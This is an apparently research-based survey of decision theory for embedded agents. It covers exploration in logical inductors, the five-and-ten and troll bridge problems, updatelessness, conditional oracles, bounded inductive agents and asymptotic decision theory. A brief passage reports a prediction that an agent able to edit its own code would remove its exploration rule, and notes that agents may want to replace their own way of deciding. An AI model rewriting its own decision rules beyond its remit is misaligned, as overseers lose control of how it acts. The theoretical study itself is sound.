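Garrabrant says the obvious objection is that a bad action could be disastrous even if the agent rarely takes it. Suppose one of two actions destroys everything of value, and the agent explores it with probability 0.01 at each decision. After 100 decisions, the chance that it has taken that action is about 63%. A falling exploration rate only postpones the disaster, because the schedule still makes the agent take every action infinitely often. *Density Zero Exploration* accepts this, and claims that the agent becomes optimal only if actions have short-term effects.

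*Musings on Exploration* (2018) argues that an agent should explore only when it expects the knowledge to be worth more than the risk, as AIXI does. The five-and-ten setting can't represent this trade-off, because each day's choice is scored separately and doesn't affect later days. The post also predicts that an agent able to edit its own code would remove an exploration rule. One commenter doubted this, since an agent might recognise that it needs the rule to reason about alternatives at all.

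Another commenter thought that most of the risk would fall on other agents. An agent with a brain of size 10¹⁰⁰⁰ could simulate one of size 10⁹⁹⁹ choosing between the same two bills, and learn from that agent's exploration. A few of the simpler agents would be harmed, but any particular agent would probably be safe. The post's author replied that under the standard rule, an agent explores just as much even when it can learn from others.

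### Exploring is not the same as choosing

Exploration shows the agent what happens when it takes an action unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character and wants somebody who wouldn't steal even if they could get away with it. A theft caused by rare exploration may go well, because the interviewer can't foresee it or doesn't think a single anomaly is worth punishing. But an applicant who steals as a matter of policy won't get the job.

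Garrabrant shows the same failure with the two bills. The agent now gets the bill it takes, plus $100 times p, where p is the market's price for "The agent takes the $5 today". This resembles Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it expects a person to take that box alone and leave a visible $1,000 behind. Here the predictor is the agent's own logical inductor. The payoffs are

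take the $5: 5 + 100p

take the $10: 10 + 100p

An agent that reliably took the $5 would have a p close to 1 and get about $105 a day. But the market sets p without information about whether the agent is about to explore, so p is the same whichever bill the agent takes when it explores, and the $10 pays $5 more whatever p is.

Suppose ε is 0.01 and the agent starts by taking the $5 on 99% of days, earning $104 each time. When it explores the $10, it gets $109, so it learns to prefer the $10. As it switches, p falls to about 0.01, and its usual payoff falls to $11. Exploring the $5 then gets it only $6, so it has no reason to switch back. With a smaller ε, its usual payoff ends up even closer to $10. Causal decision theory would also recommend the $10 on any single day, since the choice doesn't affect p. But anyone who could decide in advance what kind of agent to be would choose one that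 takes the $5.

The same thing happens in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that tries to imitate the agent and predicts about as well as the agent does. Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability q, its estimate of the probability that the agent will cooperate. With the earlier payoffs of 2, 1, 3 and 0, the agent's expected payoff is 2q if it cooperates and 2q + 1 if it defects. If both start by cooperating, each gets 2. But the opponent can't foresee the agent's exploration, so the agent gets 3 when it explores by defecting, and it learns to defect. The opponent then learns to predict defection, and both end up with 1. An exact copy would explore on the same days as the agent, so the agent would get only 1 by defecting and would keep cooperating, but this fails if the opponent's timing differs even slightly from the agent's.

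*Predictable Exploration* (2017) considers exploring on a schedule that others can predict. But if the agent's own market can predict the schedule too, its beliefs about the other actions become unreliable again. And in a prisoner's dilemma, an opponent who predicts cooperation can defect. The post suggests exploring whole policies, such as cooperating slightly more often than the agent expects its opponent to. An earlier, less informed state of the market would choose the policy. That state couldn't predict the exploration, but opponents with more time to compute could.

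### The troll bridge

Exploration can also make an action bad. In *Troll Bridge*, Demski (2019) describes an agent that wants to cross a bridge where a troll lives. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, such as exploration or inconsistent axioms. The agent gets 10 for crossing safely, −10 if the bridge blows up, and 0 for not crossing. Demski credits the results to Sam Eisenstat.

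An agent that crossed by choice would be safe, so crossing seems clearly right. But suppose that the agent gives probability 1 to whatever it has proved. Let S be the sentence "If the agent crosses today, it gets −10". Löb's theorem then leads to a proof of S:

1. Suppose the agent has a proof of S. It expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying.
2. If it crosses anyway, it isn't doing so because crossing looks better. It must be exploring, or its axioms must be inconsistent.
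3. In either case the troll blows up the bridge, so S is true.
4. The agent can prove that all this follows from a proof of S, so by Löb's theorem it can prove S.

The agent therefore stays put except when it explores, and it gets blown up every time it explores. Demski reports that a logical inductor agent might cross safely for a long time, getting 10 each time, and then find the proof and stop crossing. He doesn't give the details of that case.

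The chicken rule has the same weakness. Suppose an agent crosses whenever it gives crossing a probability of zero, and the troll blows up the bridge only in that case. A similar proof convinces the agent that crossing is bad. Even a penalty of a millionth of a unit would stop the agent from crossing for a reward of 10, because it is certain of the explosion and doesn't weigh the odds. Demski calls this a catch-22, because agents need the chicken rule to block spurious proofs, which are much more common than trolls.

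One reader thought the agent's reasoning was sane, because if it would cross only because its logic had failed, it had better not cross. Demski replied that a chess player can't know that a move is insane before working out what it leads to. If players assumed that considering a move meant they had gone mad and would play badly afterwards, they might reject good moves only because they never make them.

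Some agents avoid this problem. An agent that learns from rewards without proving anything will cross if its initial estimate of the value of crossing is high enough. Demski also notes, in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), that an agent handles the problem easily if it evaluates actions with a separate model of their consequences, as causal decision theory does. Such a model can represent crossing as safe whatever the agent proves about its own behaviour, but someone still has to supply the model.

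*Musings on Exploration* considers the problem unfair because scientists learn what causes what by running randomised trials, and a troll that punishes randomisation makes this way of learning unavailable. The post argues that one can design such a troll for almost any method of exploring. It originally made an exception for Thompson sampling, but after a commenter objected, the author agreed that a troll could punish that too, by blowing up the bridge whenever crossing isn't the agent's highest-ranked action.

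*Passing Troll Bridge* (2018) tries to get an agent that uses a logical inductor to cross the bridge. The agent receives a payoff of 1 for crossing safely, 0.5 for staying and 0 for an explosion. The post traces the problem to the way the standard algorithm limits traders' budgets. Once the deductive process has proved a sentence, no plausible world makes it false, so a trader can buy any number of shares in it without risking a loss. A single small trader can then outbid all the others. As a result, a proof about an action's payoff sets the price as soon as it appears, and the price determines the agent's choice. The argument from Löb's theorem depends on this link between proof and action.

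This also affects the five-and-ten problem. If the process proves in time that taking the $10 pays $10, a small trader can outbid the wealthy one. According to the post, Garrabrant's original proof that the agent can keep taking the $5 is therefore invalid for the standard algorithm.

The proposed repair limits how many shares a trader can buy or sell at once, and adds a rich trader, the enforcer, that bets on safe crossings. The enforcer starts buying when the expected value of crossing falls below 0.51, and spends as much as it takes to keep that value above 0.505. Since staying is worth only 0.5, the agent crosses. Nearly every crossing succeeds, so the enforcer makes money and its opponents lose money. The enforcer is in effect using the wealthy trader's method, but to hold the price at a good value instead of a bad one.

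The result is not strictly a logical inductor, because traders whose bets grow very rapidly could exploit it, but according to the post, every theorem in the original paper still holds. One step remains unproved, namely that the enforcer's opponents are very unlikely to become as rich as the enforcer through a run of luck. The repair also requires that news of explosions doesn't systematically arrive before news of safe crossings. The author calls the repair "horribly hacky" and expects the true solution not to use exploration.

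### A stronger predictor and a hidden bit

In the Newcomb example, the agent went wrong because the predictor couldn't foresee its exploration. Suppose a much more powerful predictor replaces the agent's own market, and can tell on which days the agent will explore and which option it will take. The agent then gets $5 + $100 = $105 when it explores the $5, but only $10 when it explores the $10, so it learns to take the $5 almost every day.

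Garrabrant then adds one fact that the agent knows and the predictor doesn't. Each day has a bit b, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. If b is 0, the agent gets only the bill it takes. If b is 1, it gets the bill plus $100 times the predictor's probability that it would have taken the $5 if b had been 0. Leaving exploration aside, the agent has four possible policies:

| Policy | Payoff if b = 0 | Payoff if b = 1 | Average |
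|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the $10 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Always take the $5 | $5 | $105 | $55 |
| Take the $5 if b = 0 and the $10 if b = 1 | $5 | $110 | $57.50 |
| Take the $10 if b = 0 and the $5 if b = 1 | $10 | $5 | $7.50 |

The agent learns the first policy and averages $10, when it could have averaged $57.50. On days when b is 0, the prediction doesn't affect its payoff, so taking the $10 is better by $5. On days when b is 1, the bonus depends on what the agent would have done if b had been 0. Today's choice doesn't change that, so taking the $10 is again better by $5. More exploration would only confirm that the $10 is better in both cases.

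This is a form of counterfactual mugging, a problem Vladimir Nesov published in 2009. *UDT1.01* (2024), a series of posts on decision theory for agents with limited computing power, gives a version that uses the trillionth digit of π. A predictor called Omega tells you that, before it knew whether the digit was even or odd, it committed to ask you for $10 if the digit was even, and to give you $100 if it was odd, provided that you would have paid in the even case. The digit is even, so Omega asks for the $10. Before anyone knew the digit, a policy of paying was worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45, and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. Now that you know the digit is even, paying only loses you $10.

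Demski and Garrabrant show that the problem also arises in a simple card game. Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability p that the card is high. Alice loses p² dollars. If she has a low card, showing it costs her nothing, while hiding it makes Bob say one half and costs her 25 cents. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she has one. That policy costs her 50 cents a game on average, so she does better to hide every card and lose 25 cents each time.

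An agent that can't do this has reason to change itself. If it doesn't yet know b but expects to take the $10 either way, it would prefer to commit to taking the $5 if b is 0. Garrabrant regards this instability as an especially bad sign for a decision theory, because it is hard to tell what an agent will do if it wants to replace its own way of deciding.

### Why a logical inductor has no prior to return to

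Updateless decision theory would solve the hidden-bit problem for a Bayesian agent. Under the agent's original prior, b was equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the agent would follow the policy in the third row of the table. This works because the prior already covers every observation the agent might make, and the agent's later beliefs are the prior conditioned on what it has seen.

A logical inductor's later prices don't come from its early prices in this way. They change as the market admits new traders, as others gain or lose money, and as the deductive process proves more sentences. Early on, most of the sentences that will matter later don't have considered prices. *UDT1.01* points out that traders on day n can name only polynomially many sentences in n, while the number of questions of the form "What if I took this action in that situation?" grows exponentially. The agent also can't go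 back and get the early market's price for one new sentence, because each price may depend on any other.

*Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (Garrabrant, 2017) attributes the difficulty to the agent becoming more intelligent as it learns logic. A Bayesian agent is as intelligent at the start as it will ever be, so it can choose a policy that it fully understands and have its later selves follow it. The early self of an agent that learns logic can't hold a policy that covers everything its later self might work out, so it would have to hand control to a more powerful program that it doesn't understand.

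Garrabrant had hoped to build a suitable prior with *Universal Inductors*, which start without any deductive process and take in theorems only through conditioning, but he reported that they don't work for this purpose. *A Failed Attempt at Updatelessness Using Universal Inductors* explains that they can remain uncertain about which logical theory holds, but that this differs from uncertainty about what a computation outputs. Their traders can compute digits of π no matter which theorems the agent avoids conditioning on.

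*Doubts about Updatelessness* (2018) draws the more radical conclusion that the problem is unfair, because no fact settles what the agent would do if the digit were different. The traders in a universal inductor calculate the digit in countless ways, some of them hard to recognize. To imagine a different digit, Omega would have to decide which of these calculations to alter, and consistency would force it to alter more and more of mathematics. Two agents with equally good beliefs could then get different rewards, depending on whether Omega's alterations affected the traders they rely on.

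A partial substitute is to let an early market choose the policy. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Demski runs the logical inductor for a short time and has it choose a rule for using the prices of a later, better-informed market. If the early market can't yet compute the digit of π, it assigns even and odd about the same probability and chooses to pay Omega. The method also takes the $10 in the original five-and-ten problem, because the early market explores different policies. But it probably fails on the troll bridge. Even an early market has to run for longer on later days if its choices are to improve, so it eventually finds the proof that crossing is bad.

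Demski calls the method a dirty trick because it depends on stopping the first market at the right moment. If it stops too early, its prices are still nonsense, and if it stops too late, they already reflect the digit. *UDT1.01* shows how hard this line is to draw. Paying seems right if Omega asks about the trillionth digit of π, but not if it asks about the third, which most people know is 4 (counting the initial 3 as the first). The series proposes giving the early market time on each question in proportion to the question's length, so that it could answer new questions but not compute a distant digit. The price of a sentence could then depend only on the prices of sentences that are no longer than it, or the market could use some similar ordering. The author reports that several technical obstacles remain.

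## Two alternatives to exploration

An agent that explores learns about an action by taking it, which costs money and may be disastrous. Two other approaches try to keep an agent from getting stuck on the $5. One defines the probability of an outcome given an untaken action as a limit, so the agent doesn't have to take the action. The other doesn't use such probabilities and judges ways of deciding by the rewards they bring.

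### Oracles that compare conditional probabilities

Jessica Taylor proposed the limit in 2018, in *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*. An evidential agent with an ordinary reflective oracle can take the $5 forever, because the oracle can give any answer about an action that has probability zero. Taylor noticed that this outcome is extremely unstable, because the agent's conditional probabilities are exactly right if it takes the $10 with any positive probability.

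A conditional oracle is a table of answers to questions of the form "Is M₁ more likely to output 1, given that N₁ outputs 1, than M₂ is, given that N₂ outputs 1?" The machines belong to a finite set, and each one always halts, outputs 0 or 1, and queries the oracle only about machines in the set. A random draw selects one table, which every machine uses, whereas an ordinary reflective oracle randomises separately for each call.

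Let Q be the distribution from which the table comes. To avoid dividing by zero, the rule for correct answers about Q compares two products:

P(M₁ and N₁ output 1) × P(N₂ outputs 1)

P(M₂ and N₂ output 1) × P(N₁ outputs 1)

The answer must be yes if the upper product is larger and no if it is smaller. If they are equal, any answer is allowed. When one of the conditions has probability zero, both products are zero, so this rule alone would still let the agent take the $5.

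Taylor closes the gap with *fully mixed* distributions, which give every possible table a positive probability. Suppose a sequence of these distributions approaches Q, and each has a set of answers that is correct about it. If these sets of answers approach a limit, that limit is an acceptable set of answers about Q. Averages of such limits are acceptable too. Q is reflective if it is one of its own acceptable sets of answers.

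Kakutani's theorem again shows that a reflective distribution exists, and averages are included because the theorem needs a convex set. Taylor proves this only for finite sets of machines and leaves the infinite case open. A commenter on *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* describes the result as a black box that is always right and a limit of black boxes that are slightly wrong.

### Why the agent takes the $10

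Let the agent's program A output 1 if it takes the $10 and 0 if it takes the $5. The world's program U outputs 1 with a probability equal to the agent's utility, which is 1 for the $10 and 1/2 for the $5. The agent asks whether U is more likely to output 1 given that it takes the $10 than given that it takes the $5. It takes the $10 if the answer is yes. The proof that it always does so has four steps:

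1. Suppose Q is reflective, and consider any fully mixed distribution near Q. Some tables answer yes and others no, and both kinds have positive probability, so the agent takes each bill with positive probability.
2. Both conditional probabilities are therefore defined. They are 1 for the $10 and 1/2 for the $5, so the only correct answer is yes, with certainty.
3. This holds for every distribution in the sequence, so the limit of the answers is also yes with certainty. The same is true of any average of such limits.
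4. Q is one of these averages because it is reflective. The agent therefore takes the $10 with probability 1.

We can also see what goes wrong if the agent always takes the $5. In nearby distributions where it takes the $10 with probability 0.01, then 0.0001, and so on, the correct answer is always yes. The answers therefore can't approach the certain no that would make the agent take the $5.

Unlike an exploring agent, this one doesn't lose money to gain its knowledge, because the distributions in which it sometimes takes the $5 appear only in the definition.

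In Newcomb's problem, the agent's choice depends on how the predictor works. If the predictor runs the agent's program with the same table, its prediction is right even in the nearby distributions. Taking one box is then worth $1 million and taking both is worth $1,000, so the agent takes one. If the predictor knows only the odds of each answer, its prediction is independent of the draw. The agent then takes both boxes, just as an exploring agent does when the predictor can't foresee its exploration.

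### Trembling hands and dependency equilibria

Taylor compares the method to trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, which the economist Reinhard Selten introduced in 1975. This is a Nash equilibrium that is robust to small mistakes. Some sequence of strategies in which every player takes every action with positive probability must converge to the equilibrium, and each player's equilibrium strategy must be a best response to the other players' strategies at every step of the sequence.

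For example, suppose two players each get 1 if both choose A, and 0 otherwise. Both choosing B is a Nash equilibrium, because neither gains by changing alone. But if the other player might choose A by mistake, however rarely, A is better than B. Trembling-hand equilibrium therefore rules out B, and conditional oracles rule it out for the same reason.

The two differ because Selten's players make independent mistakes, while machines that share a table can make correlated ones. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2, 1, 3 and 0, suppose that both agents nearly always cooperate and that when either defects, the other almost always does too. Defecting is then worth about 1 and cooperating about 2, so mutual cooperation is consistent. Mutual defection is also consistent if the mistakes are independent, and it is the only outcome that trembling-hand equilibrium allows.

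Wolfgang Spohn had reached a similar idea without oracles in *Dependency Equilibria* (2007). He considers a joint distribution over the actions of two players. It is a dependency equilibrium if every action that a player takes with positive probability has the highest expected utility conditional on taking it. For actions of probability zero, he too takes limits over distributions that give every pair of actions a positive probability.

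The prisoner's dilemma has a whole family of dependency equilibria. For any x from 0 to 1, one of them has these probabilities:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | x(1 + x)/2 | x(1 − x)/2 |
| Ann defects | x(1 − x)/2 | (1 − x)(2 − x)/2 |

If Ann cooperates, Bob does so with probability (1 + x)/2, so cooperating is worth 1 + x to her. If she defects, Bob cooperates with probability x/2, so defecting is worth 3x/2 + (1 − x/2), which is also 1 + x. Both actions are equally good for her, and the same is true for Bob. The players can therefore get any payoff from 1 to 2. Agents with a conditional oracle can play the same mixtures, because an oracle may give any answer when two options are equally good.

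Spohn also proves that a pair of definite actions is a dependency equilibrium if both players like it at least as much as some Nash equilibrium. Each distribution in the sequence mixes the pair with the Nash equilibrium, whose weight shrinks to zero. A player who departs from the pair must then be in the Nash part of the mixture, where no action has a higher expected payoff than the equilibrium.

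Dependency equilibria seem to require each player's choice to influence the other's, which Spohn admits looks like "causal nonsense". He answers that a common cause could produce the correlation between their choices. Spohn and Radzvilas, in *Dependency Equilibria Extending Nash Equilibria to Entangled Belief Systems*, note that in the standard theory, players treat their choices as evidentially independent because the choices are causally independent. That reasoning fails for programs with a conditional oracle because the shared table is a common cause of what they all do.

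Spohn's definition is more permissive than Taylor's. It includes every Nash equilibrium, even the one in which both players choose B, because the value of choosing A also falls to zero in the limit. A conditional oracle compares A and B before taking the limit, when A is still slightly better.

Correlation doesn't always help the players. In matching pennies, suppose each player chooses heads half the time, but the coins match with probability m. Whether they play heads or tails, the matcher wins with probability m and the switcher with probability 1 − m, so neither has a reason to prefer one side. Every m is therefore a dependency equilibrium, and a conditional oracle allows any m strictly between 0 and 1. The matcher might win only 1% of the time, although it could win half the time by flipping a private coin.

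### An empty threat

To handle more than two actions, Taylor splits the agent into parts, each of which either takes an action or passes control to the next. Taylor first argued, using an example with bills of $5, $10 and $15, that the method would still work, but later added a note that it sometimes fails. A comment below *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* gives the counterexample.

The agent's first part chooses between a payoff of 0 and passing control to the second part, which chooses between payoffs of 1/2 and 1. Both parts aim to maximize the agent's payoff, so the first should pass control and the second should choose 1. But the second part can get stuck on 1/2. The table below gives one possible nearby distribution. The second part's program has an output even when the first part doesn't pass control.

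| First part | Second part | Probability | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes control | Chooses 1/2 | 0.995 | 1/2 |
| Passes control | Chooses 1 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Takes 0 | Chooses 1/2 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Takes 0 | Chooses 1 | 0.003 | 0 |

Given that the second part chooses 1, the first part has taken 0 three times out of four, so the expected payoff is 0.25. Given that it chooses 1/2, the expected payoff is about 0.5. With correct answers, the first part therefore passes control and the second chooses 1/2. The comparison doesn't change if the three small probabilities shrink to zero in the same proportions, so passing control and choosing 1/2 is a reflective outcome.

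The second part chooses as if the first part would take 0 whenever the second part chose 1. This assumption determines the second part's choice even though the first part takes 0 with probability zero. If the two parts made mistakes independently, choosing 1 would be worth nearly 1, and the possibility of the first part taking 0 would not affect the second part's choice.

According to the comment, one question could compare all the actions at once, which would avoid splitting a single choice into parts, but the problem is still serious for agents that make several decisions in sequence and for separate agents with the same payoff. As with the embedded agents discussed earlier, the value of an untaken action depends on which sequence of beliefs leads to the limit. Different sequences give different answers here, although they all give the same answer in the five-and-ten problem.

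### Hypotheses that promise rewards

Oesterheld and colleagues use a decision problem that doesn't need to define what reward an untaken action would have brought. Each day, the agent faces a new set of options, chooses one, and gets a reward between 0 and 1, which it also estimates in advance.

A *hypothesis* is a program that recommends an option each day and promises a reward for taking it. The agent is a *boundedly rational inductive agent* for a given class of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within some time limit, if it meets two requirements:

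- **No overestimation.** In the long run, the agent's average estimate must not exceed its average reward.
- **Coverage.** Suppose a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate on infinitely many days. The agent must then have tested it by taking the options it recommends, and the tests must justify rejecting it. To measure this, add up reward minus promise over the days of testing. On the days when the agent rejects the hypothesis, this running total must fall without limit.

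We can apply this to the five-and-ten problem by dividing the payoffs by 20, so that the $10 gives a reward of 0.5 and the $5 gives 0.25. One hypothesis always recommends the $10 and promises 0.5. The reward always equals that promise, so the hypothesis's running total stays at zero however often the agent tests it. The agent can therefore reject it on only finitely many days, after which the agent's estimate is always at least 0.5. Since the agent can't overestimate, its average reward must also reach 0.5 in the long run, so the share of days on which it takes the $10 approaches 100%.

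A hypothesis that the $10 pays nothing promises little, and low promises can't stop the agent from testing higher ones, so the wealthy trader from the five-and-ten problem has no counterpart here. A false high promise can lead the agent to take a bad option, but the agent then finds out that the promise is false.

The approach also works when the agent's choice affects the rewards of the other options. In one of the paper's examples, option a₀ gives a reward of 0.5. Option a₁ gives 1 if the agent's program chooses a₀, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew the value of both options would always prefer the one it doesn't choose, which is a contradiction. But whenever the agent takes a₁, it gets 0. A hypothesis that recommends a₀ and predicts a reward of 0.5 is always right, so the agent learns to take a₀.

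### An auction among hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by having hypotheses compete in a daily auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if it has less. The agent takes the option the highest bidder recommends and uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward.

Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance. For example, the i-th hypothesis on the list might get 1/(n × i²) on day n. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, so none is excluded forever, but their combined daily allowance falls to zero. The agent's total overestimate can't exceed the total allowance, so its average overestimate also falls to zero.

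Suppose the first hypothesis on the list recommends the $5 and falsely promises a reward of 1. To win, it has to outbid the honest hypothesis, which bids 0.5 once it can afford to. Each win then costs it more than 0.5 and earns it 0.25, a loss of at least 0.25. Its allowance over a million days is about 14.4, enough for fewer than 60 wins. An agent that explores with a fixed probability of 0.01 would take the $5 on about 10,000 of those days.

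Without promises, an agent that follows whichever hypothesis has earned the most on average can choose a worse one if it tests them on different kinds of days. Suppose one hypothesis always recommends the best option, but the agent tests it only when the options yield 0.2 and 0.4. Another recommends the worst option that yields more than 0.5, and the agent tests it only when the options yield 0.6 and 0.9. The first averages 0.4 and the second 0.6, so the worse hypothesis looks better. Promises prevent this because the agent judges each hypothesis by what it promised on that day.

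### What these agents achieve

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the auction takes only slightly longer to run than the hypotheses it considers. It can't be as fast as they are if, on infinitely many days, the agent has a choice and estimates its reward at less than 1. If it were, some hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1, and the agent would never test it.

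Their theorem on guaranteed payoffs generalises the argument about the $10. Suppose an efficient program can identify an option each day that pays at least some known amount whenever the agent takes it. In the long run, the agent's average reward is then at least the average of those amounts. In Newcomb's problem with an accurate predictor, taking one box always pays $1 million, so the agent learns to take one box.

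Another theorem covers payoffs that no efficient program can predict. If an option's payoffs look random and have a known average, the agent earns at least that average. For example, suppose one option's payoff is a distant binary digit of π and the other's is a known amount. If no efficient program can predict the digits, the agent learns to choose the digit when the known amount is below 0.5 and the known amount when it is above 0.5.

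A more common standard for learning is *regret*, the difference between what an agent earned and what it could have earned by choosing differently. Oesterheld and colleagues object to this standard with a version of Newcomb's problem. Let p be the probability that the agent takes option a₁. The payoffs are

a₁: 1/4 + p/2

a₂: 1/4 + 3p/4

An agent that always takes a₁ earns 3/4 but has regret 1/4, because a₂ would have earned 1. Always taking a₂ leaves no regret but earns only 1/4, so minimising regret here means earning as little as possible. This is one reason the paper doesn't require agents to randomise, even though independent random choices would let them keep their regret low.

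### Games between these agents

When two of these agents play a game repeatedly, they can settle into many different patterns of play. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for any mixture of outcomes that gives each player more than it can guarantee itself with a single definite action, some pair of agents ends up playing almost exactly that mixture. Conversely, each agent earns at least that guaranteed amount, as long as it considers a few very simple hypotheses.

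In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can guarantee itself a reward of 1 by defecting, so both players can learn to cooperate and get 2 each. Their cooperation depends on when they test their hypotheses, not on fear of retaliation in later rounds, since they care only about the current reward.

For example, suppose both players cooperate on 98% of days and estimate a payoff of 1.5. On each of the other days, one player tests hypotheses that promise more than 1.5, while the other defects. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 3 earns only 1, so its running total falls by 2 with every test, and the agent can keep rejecting it. Defecting on one of the cooperative days would have earned 3, but the agent can meet the coverage requirement without testing the hypothesis on those days.

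The theorem shows that cooperation is possible, but not that the agents will reach it. Other patterns, including bad ones, are just as consistent. In matching pennies, neither heads nor tails guarantees a win, so a player can guarantee itself only 0. The matcher can therefore end up winning 1% of rounds, as it could with a conditional oracle.

### What testing still costs

The agent doesn't have to test hypotheses that predict less reward than it already expects. If it is sure of getting the highest possible reward, it needs no further tests. Otherwise, some hypotheses will keep predicting more than it expects, and it has to keep testing them. In the five-and-ten problem, these tests become rare, and the average reward lost to them falls to zero.

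But a single test can be a disaster. If an option would destroy everything of value, some hypothesis in a large class will recommend it and promise a reward of 1. The agent can't keep rejecting this hypothesis forever without testing it. The guarantees don't count the damage to later days, because the theory scores each decision separately.

Like exploration, tests can mislead an agent about a policy. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem can't foresee tests, the agent may find the box empty when it tests taking one box, and the theorem on guaranteed payoffs no longer applies. The auction needs no random choices, so a predictor with enough time could foresee its tests by running the auction.

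### Asymptotic decision theory

Asymptotic decision theory combines a logical inductor with explicit models of what would happen if the agent behaved differently. Each model, called an *embedder*, is a function that takes a strategy and returns the payoff it would earn. The agent chooses an embedder in two steps:

1. It discards embedders that don't match reality when it puts its own program into them.
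2. Among the rest, it picks the embedder that promises the highest payoff, and copies the strategy that does best there.

Suppose the agent has been taking the $5. One embedder correctly implies that taking the $10 pays $10, and another implies that it pays nothing. Both match what the agent has seen, but the agent is optimistic and acts on the higher payoff, so it takes the $10 without deliberate exploration. If an embedder falsely implies that taking the $5 pays $1,000, the agent tries that, gets $5, and discards the embedder.

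*Where does ADT Go Wrong?* describes the main success of asymptotic decision theory (ADT) as a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. In this problem, an exploring agent learns to take both boxes. An ADT agent instead estimates how a program that always takes one box would do. Even a weak predictor can foresee that this program will take one box, so the agent copies it and gets the million.

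The same kind of reasoning causes trouble in the game of chicken. Two drivers head towards each other. A driver gets 1 for going straight while the other swerves, 0.8 for swerving, and 0 in a crash. *Where does ADT Go Wrong?* considers three embedders for an agent that plays against a copy of itself:

- **Copy** puts the strategy being evaluated into both cars.
- **Spoofer** puts it into one car. The driver of the other car knows which strategy it faces and responds to it.
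- **Delusion** also puts it into one car, but the other driver always believes that it faces an agent using asymptotic decision theory.

All three embedders match reality when the agent puts its own program into them. The spoofer is the most optimistic, because in it the other driver swerves for anyone who always goes straight. Both agents therefore go straight and crash. *Where does ADT Go Wrong?* attributes the crash to the way the agent tests whether an embedder matches reality. It proposes putting the strategy the agent finally selects into the embedder, instead of the agent's own program.

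Whether the agents keep crashing depends on which embedders the theory allows. If an embedder can treat two programs that behave identically differently, the spoofer can predict 1 for a simple program that always goes straight while correctly predicting 0 for the agent itself. If payoffs depend only on behaviour, the market learns from the crashes that always going straight earns 0, and the agents no longer favour the spoofer.

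Chicken remains a problem even without the spoofer, as *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (2018) explains. The best strategy in the copy embedder is to swerve 90% of the time, which earns 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.81. Suppose the agents use this embedder on 90% of days and the delusion embedder on the rest. Each then swerves on 81% of days, so going straight also has an expected payoff of 0.81 in the delusion embedder. The market can't predict which embedder the agent will use. But both agents use the delusion embedder on the same days and crash every time, so they average 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.73.

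The post fixes this by adding a test. The test takes the payoff an embedder predicts, subtracts the market's expected payoff conditional on the agent using that embedder, and multiplies the difference by the probability that the agent uses it. For the delusion embedder, the product is 0.1 × (0.81 − 0) = 0.081, so the embedder fails the test. If the agent almost never uses an embedder, the product is close to zero however inaccurate the conditional price is, so a wealthy trader can't exclude a good embedder by mispricing it.

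With this repair, the agent's average payoff eventually matches that of the best strategy in the true embedder if the list of embedders is finite, the true one passes both tests, and the market learns the payoffs accurately enough. According to the post, it is very hard to guarantee that the true embedder passes.

Optimism is also dangerous when the list of embedders is infinite. Suppose pressing a button always gives the agent an electric shock. For every number n, some embedder implies that the button shocks the agent n times and then rewards it forever. However many shocks the agent has had, one of these embedders still fits its experience, so the optimistic agent keeps pressing the button.

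### Training traders on counterfactuals

One could also try to make a logical inductor predict the consequences of each action directly. In *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, Benson-Tilsen gives every trader a possible action as an extra input. The market then produces a separate set of prices for each action, and the agent takes the action whose prices imply the highest expected utility. This method doesn't divide by the probability of the action, so that probability can be zero.

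But the market scores traders only on their trades about the action the agent actually takes. A wealthy trader can therefore still keep the agent taking the $5 by predicting that the $10 action yields nothing. Because the agent never takes the $10, the trader never loses money on this false prediction. Benson-Tilsen concedes that the scheme probably has this problem, and presents the scheme as a natural baseline.

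The table compares these methods with exploration at a fixed rate ε.

| Method | Five-and-ten problem | Newcomb's problem | Main assumptions | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Takes the $10 except on a share of days that keeps returning to about ε or less | Takes both boxes if the predictor can't foresee exploration, and one if it can | Exploration is unpredictable to traders, and news of payoffs arrives in time | Tries disastrous actions, and avoids the troll's bridge except when exploring |
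| Conditional oracles | Always takes the $10 | Takes one box if the predictor uses the same oracle answers, and both if it knows only the odds | An oracle for a finite set of machines | Empty threats can keep the agent from its best option |
| Bounded inductive rationality | Takes the $10 on a share of days approaching 100% | Takes one box on a share of days approaching 100%, if that always pays the million | An endless series of decisions, each scored separately | Tests disastrous options, and allows bad outcomes in games |
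| Asymptotic decision theory | Learns to take the $10 | Takes one box, even if the predictor is weaker than the agent | A finite list of embedders that includes the true one | Can crash into its own copy in chicken |
| Inductors trained on counterfactuals | Can keep taking the $5 | No guarantee | Traders receive a possible action as input | Never scores predictions about untaken actions |

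## What can be computed

The definition of a reflective oracle specifies which answers are correct but not how to find them. No program can calculate them all, though some programs make guesses that converge to them. Logical inductors seem more practical because Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm for one, but nobody can calculate in advance when the inductor's prices will become accurate.

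### No program computes a reflective oracle

Suppose a program could calculate, to within 1/3, the probability that some reflective oracle answers 1 to any given question. We could then write a program D that works as follows:

1. Obtain D's own code by quining.
2. Calculate the probability that the oracle answers 1 to the question "Does D output 1 with probability greater than 1/2?"
3. Output 0 if the result is above 1/2, and 1 otherwise.

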